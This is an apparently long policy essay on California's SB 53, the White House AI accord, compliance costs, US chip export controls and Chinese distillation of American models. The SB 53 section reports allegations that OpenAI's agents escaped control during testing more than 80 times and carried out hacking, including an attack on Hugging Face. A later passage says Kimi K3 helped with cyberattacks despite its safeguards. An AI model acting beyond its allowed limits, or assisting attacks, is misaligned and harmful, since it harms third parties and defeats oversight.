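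In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On 4 September, Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, joined an Illinois legislator in urging AI companies to form a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), so they evidently did not think their laws were enough.

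### Whether anyone is complying

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The published frameworks don't show whether companies are complying, because they describe what companies intend to do.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted before the law took effect that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent" instead of verified compliance.

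The public also cannot yet count the incident reports that developers may already have filed. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If that is true, the state learned the total from an investigation, which suggests that SB 53 reports had not revealed it.

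Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the lawsuit also accuses the company of obstructing the state's inquiries. No court has ruled on these claims.

He seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants under the unfair-competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than either sum.

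OpenAI has announced changes to its testing, including more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. These are real changes in conduct, but they followed an attack that embarrassed the company, and no report or audit under SB 53 had called for them.

SB 53's supporters can fairly answer that it was partly meant to collect evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend it on this basis, calling it a "critical first step", and say that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the paper now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives reports under SB 53, so they are well informed but not entirely independent.

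### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful comparison because it asks for some of the same things as these laws without being a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that in early October companies were only beginning to put it into practice.

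The accord's signatories have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Neither deadline had passed by early December.

If the companies keep to it, they will have outside auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits. But the deadlines require the companies to choose their auditors before the minimum standards exist. An auditor might also check a company against rules the company helped write.

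The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. One reason may be that outsiders can see watermarking but mostly can't see weight security. Audits under the accord would be easier to trust if the auditors published their findings.

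### Which developers the thresholds cover

Critics fear that these laws will protect the largest developers from competition. The thresholds make that less likely because they put most of the duties on those developers.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The same calculation for Z.ai's GLM-5 gives about 7 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for Mistral Large 2, a French model.

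| Developer | Large developer under SB 53? | Above the EU's compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, because SpaceX's revenue counts | Yes |
| Mistral, judging by Mistral Large 2 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai, judging by GLM-5 | No | No |
| DeepSeek, judging by V3 | No | No |

These three developers' newer models may have used more compute, so some answers could change.

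SB 53 thus does not cover the makers of cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. An earlier draft would have set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law set it at $500 million.

The revenue threshold can also exempt well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Even if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would not have to publish a safety framework. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would have to publish a report on the model only when it released that model.

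### What compliance costs

Opponents of SB 53 have predicted harms more often than they have measured them. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* says that detailed reports could reveal trade secrets and "impose heavy compliance burdens". Both the institute and the Reason Foundation favour limited government, but the Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for leaving developers room to experiment.

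The best-known cost figures concern an early draft of the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It said a small business using a high-risk AI system could pay up to €400,000.

The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped produce the underlying figures for the European Commission, objected to how the think tank used them. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality-management system, which many companies already had. The centre was defending its own work for the institution that had proposed the law, but its point about double counting is sound.

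Both estimates concern products such as hiring software and medical devices, so they are of little use for judging the effect on frontier developers. A cost of €400,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at California's threshold. Even the $5 million compliance cost assumed in the earlier theoretical example is at most 1 per cent of a large developer's revenue. Such costs are unlikely to drive a company out of the market, though the cost of delaying a model's release could be much larger.

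### The precedent of Europe's privacy law

The strongest evidence that regulation can favour large technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. It was meant mainly to give people more control over their personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services before the law took effect and through the rest of 2018. A week after it took effect, the websites were using about 15 per cent fewer suppliers.

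Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration rose by 17 per cent on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. The index would rise by the same percentage if a market of seven equal firms became a market of six. Google and Facebook increased their relative shares.

By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although the change persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most. The GDPR probably caused the fall in the first week, because few other events could have made thousands of websites drop suppliers at once. The cause of the later recovery is less clear. Websites may have decided that regulators would not enforce the law strictly, or suppliers may have learned to comply.

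*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects on small software makers. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

The departures may have mattered little, since many apps in the store had hardly any users. The fall in new apps is more worrying because developers cannot easily predict which apps will become popular. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit and nobody can tell in advance which one, halving the number of launches halves the number of hits. The economists used a model of the app market to estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, and it depends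 more on assumptions than the counts of apps do.

### Why the GDPR may be a poor guide to AI laws

The GDPR applies to organisations of almost any size that handle personal data. It relaxes some record-keeping rules for small firms, but a two-person app company still needs a legal basis for collecting its users' data. SB 53 would require nothing of that company unless it trained a frontier model, which costs many millions of dollars. None of the developers that SB 53 covers are closely comparable to the app makers that left Google's store.

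The EU's AI rules are somewhat closer to the GDPR because the duties for the most powerful models have no revenue exemption. Mistral has to meet the same duties as Google with a fraction of the revenue. But the compute threshold still exempts any start-up that cannot afford a very large training run.

Large developers could still benefit from how customers choose suppliers. Websites may have kept Google and dropped smaller suppliers partly because they trusted Google to comply, or to survive a fine if it didn't. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer with a published framework and an outside auditor. A start-up exempt from the law might then have to pay for a similar framework and audit to win the contract.

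The revenue threshold may also discourage growth, as theory predicts. If several developers kept their revenue just below $500 million, or sold themselves to a larger company shortly before reaching it, that would be evidence that the laws discourage challengers. Researchers would have to examine each case, because so few developers train models of this size that a statistical pattern is unlikely to emerge.

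## Chip export controls and limits on distillation

American safety laws do little to restrain developers in China. To counter these rivals, some American developers support limits on the sale of advanced chips and action against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both measures are meant to make Chinese AI harder to build, at least in theory, while a procurement ban like the one on DeepSeek restricts who can use it.

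### Who supports these measures

Anthropic supports both chip export controls and limits on distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company called for tighter export controls to extend America's lead, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker competitors, so critics can accuse it of regulatory capture here too.

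The US government's stated aim for its chip export controls is national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, said its latest rule would stop Chinese companies and others from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries (BIS, 2026). But Trump administration officials disagree about how strictly to limit chip sales abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

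Nvidia, which designs most of the restricted chips, opposed the controls for years. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure that had cost Nvidia sales and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. By November 2026 Huang had left the post, and Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though Washington allowed some sales. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

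Researchers who build open models have more at stake in the rules on distillation, because many of them train small models on larger models' answers. Nathan Lambert proposes countering China's lead in open models by building more American ones, but a broad ban on distillation could make that harder.

### The chip rules since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections between chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for it in April 2025 and said that summer it would grant licences. In December it agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a share of the revenue.

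Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

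The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Because the rule controls the chips rather than remote access to them, BIS may avoid the legal question, raised by the Fable 5 order, of whether using a computer from abroad counts as an export.

BIS published the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which fits the reports of disagreement inside the administration. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. House Democrats are looking into whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, an investigation of chips diverted through Singapore (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

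### What fewer chips do to a developer

Training time is roughly the number of operations a model needs divided by the number its chips complete each second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and 40,000 would take 72 days.

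Developers also use chips to test ideas before a large training run and to answer customers' requests. A developer short of chips has to turn customers away, serve them slowly or postpone its next model.

The November threshold still leaves developers able to do smaller training runs and to serve customers. By the same arithmetic, a data centre with 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about four months for one the size of DeepSeek's V3. Developers can also spread customers' requests over many small data centres much more easily than they can spread a training run. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them for customers abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

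### How many chips China has

Public figures for China's computing power are old or rough. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated, from a partial list of large computing clusters, that the United States had about three-quarters of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Both figures predate most of the models that people now cite as proof that China has caught up.

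Smuggling may have supplied more. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If an H100 and its share of the servers and cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, that much power would run roughly a million H100s, five times Kessler's limit for a year of Huawei's production. The comparison is crude because the smuggling estimate covers several years and several kinds of chip. But if it is even half right, large numbers of restricted chips were getting past the controls while Chinese developers were catching up.

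Chips rented abroad add to this total. Cornelißen cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model when it came out in July 2026.

### How many months behind

Most estimates of China's lag measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap matters more for policy, but it is a forecast.

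Epoch AI has the longest series of backward-looking estimates. The most disputed estimates concern two models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek assessed V4 in a technical report that Willison quotes, and CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, also evaluated it. For Kimi K3, the highest and lowest estimates come from Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, and from a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* covers Fedasiuk's report.

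| Estimate | Method | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | When American and Chinese models reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek on V4, April 2026 | Its own judgement, from reasoning tests | About 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI on V4, using DeepSeek's scores | American models with similar published scores | About 2 months |
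| CAISI on V4, using its own tests | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| Mowshowitz on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Personal judgement of benchmarks and practical use | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Fedasiuk on Kimi K3 | Comparison with the newest American models | A few weeks |

CAISI treats models like pupils and tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

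p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

V4 did best on familiar kinds of test. It and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one university's mathematics competition, but V4 scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 per cent on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Unpublished tests are better evidence because developers can train towards public ones. CAISI is part of a government that wants to lead in AI, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

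SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. An error of that size matters because the performance gap between American and Chinese models is small. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May (ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The Stanford and Bloomberg figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between April and June. Converting them into a lead in months would require knowing how fast scores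 were rising.

Much of the disagreement over how far Kimi K3 trailed the leading models comes from measuring against different release dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and one ranking placed it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out five weeks earlier, so on that ranking China was five weeks behind. But Anthropic had announced an early version of Mythos for selected organisations in April. If that model was already better than Kimi K3, the lag was more than three months.

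The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3 beat both American models in a front-end coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers jointly found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). For a government worried about cyberattacks, the hacking result is more reassuring than the coding result, though Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it was capable of (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

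A lag of four to eight months between Chinese and American models in general ability fits most of the evidence for the first half of 2026. It is less certain whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's figures suggest that it is, since open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months since January. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that V4 did not narrow the gap and that the gap may even be widening.

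### The accusation of industrial-scale distillation

To distil a model, a developer asks it difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains another model on them. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation can transfer particular skills cheaply, but not everything a leading model can do.

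In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said the companies hid behind resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched routes when they were blocked. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained this way.

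In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such records are good evidence of who was asking and how often, but not of how much the answers improved a Chinese model, because Anthropic cannot see how its rivals trained their models.

Some details in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies state that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but even then, both American models came out after the period they gave.

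Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as claimed, but it had little time to do so. Because of the suspension, Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for only about two and a half weeks before Kimi K3's release. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, when developers teach a model particular skills, but not to build the model from the start.

A model can learn much more from worked solutions to hard problems than from the same amount of ordinary web text, so distillation could matter even if it supplies a tiny share of the training data. Even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3.

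Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment. They are right that distillation is standard, since it is legal and common elsewhere, and the American advisory also calls it legitimate and useful. Their defence is weaker where distillation involves using false accounts to break a supplier's terms. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the government encourages distillation in general but does not tell companies to distil American models.

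An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, but the second view fits the dates and volumes better. But Kimi K3's uneven abilities suggest distillation played some part. The Decoder says it may explain why the model is weak at hacking, and American developers' filters block many of the answers a distiller would need to copy that skill.

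How much of China's progress comes from distillation also affects Amodei's proposal that American developers slow down together. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. If distillation is the main source of progress, Chinese developers would also slow down once they had no better American models to copy. They would catch up if most of the progress is homegrown.

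### Whether developers can stop it

The American agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would spoil the distillers' training data, but a mistake would harm a legitimate customer. A business that sends millions of requests can look like a distiller, and it might never learn why its answers had become worse.

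Better safeguards against distillation seem to have slowed at least one developer. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next large model, GLM-5.5, partly because these safeguards had become increasingly effective (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). This is one anonymous account, and large training runs are often late for other reasons.

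Moonshot, on the other hand, began distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. As with a model ban, the effect of cutting off access depends on how good the substitutes are. The American advisory also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used. Because that model is open-weight, Moonshot could run it on its own computers, where OpenAI would have no accounts to monitor.

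### Two readings of the chip controls

Supporters of the controls believe the restrictions preserved an American lead that China would otherwise have erased. The best evidence is what Chinese developers did to get American chips and what they expect to happen without them. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's delayed model could slip into 2027. The companies would not face such delays if they could easily replace American chips.

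Moonshot built Kimi K3 with help from chips that the earlier rules did not keep from it, so the model's success is little evidence of how China would do under rules that worked. This also weakens the common argument that Kimi K3's success proves the controls failed.

Critics believe the controls led Chinese developers to use computation more efficiently. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored only about two points below xAI's Grok 4 on the capabilities index with less than a hundredth of the estimated training computation, although Epoch labels its computation estimate for Grok 4 speculative. A fairer comparison is between two open-weight models from the summer of 2025 that took about the same amount of computation to train. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140, though their margins of error overlap slightly.

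The November rule seems to have prompted more work on efficiency. Four days after it took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says can match models with two to three trillion. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* finds that V4's design shows progress towards running on Chinese technology.

But efficiency saves money, so Chinese developers had a reason to pursue it even without export controls. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to the AI Index, and a poorer developer would economise even if it could buy any chip. Distillation may also explain some of the apparent efficiency, since the training figures for a Chinese model leave out the computation used to produce the American models' answers it learned from. Beijing was already pursuing self-supply before 2022, spending heavily on a domestic chip industry.

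Both readings could be true at different times. Controls could slow China for several years and still leave it with better chips of its own at the end. Whether that is worthwhile for the United States depends on how much it gains from being ahead in those years.

### How to tell the readings apart

Epoch AI's series comparing Chinese and American models begins in 2023, after the first chip rule, so it provides no baseline from before the controls. The November rule offers a better chance of measuring an effect because it affects Chinese developers unequally. A developer that rented many Nvidia chips abroad, as Moonshot did, stands to lose far more than one that trains on chips inside China.

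Researchers could follow both groups through 2027 with difference-in-differences. If the controls protect America's lead, the developers that lost overseas chips should fall further behind than the others and stay there. If the controls mainly encourage efficiency, those developers should fall behind briefly and then improve faster per unit of computation. Because the data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, the first results are at least several months away. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled, but that figure measures lost sales rather than lost capability.

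Two things could distort the comparison. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation in the same months, so researchers would need to know which Chinese companies had depended on answers from American models. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so if Moonshot found a more efficient way to train, its rivals could copy it, and the study would understate how much the controls had encouraged efficiency.

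France's Mistral could serve as a further check, because it has much less money than the American leaders but can buy Nvidia's chips freely. If Chinese developers' efficiency has improved much faster than Mistral's since 2022, a shortage of money alone is unlikely to explain their gains.

### China's own export controls

China may restrict AI exports too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to running a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and most AI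 technology would remain freely exportable.

The proposal came five weeks after the American advisory on distillation and could be a reply to it, but it came a month before the new chip rule. Together, the two countries' rules could make things harder for Chinese developers. A company that trained a model in China and ran it in Malaysia might need Beijing's permission to send the model there, while the data centre's suppliers would need Washington's permission for the chips.

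Americans could also be affected. Chinese open-weight models handle more than half the traffic on OpenRouter, and even simplified licensing would let Beijing delay or refuse a release. Companies could keep using versions they had already downloaded but would have to find newer models elsewhere.
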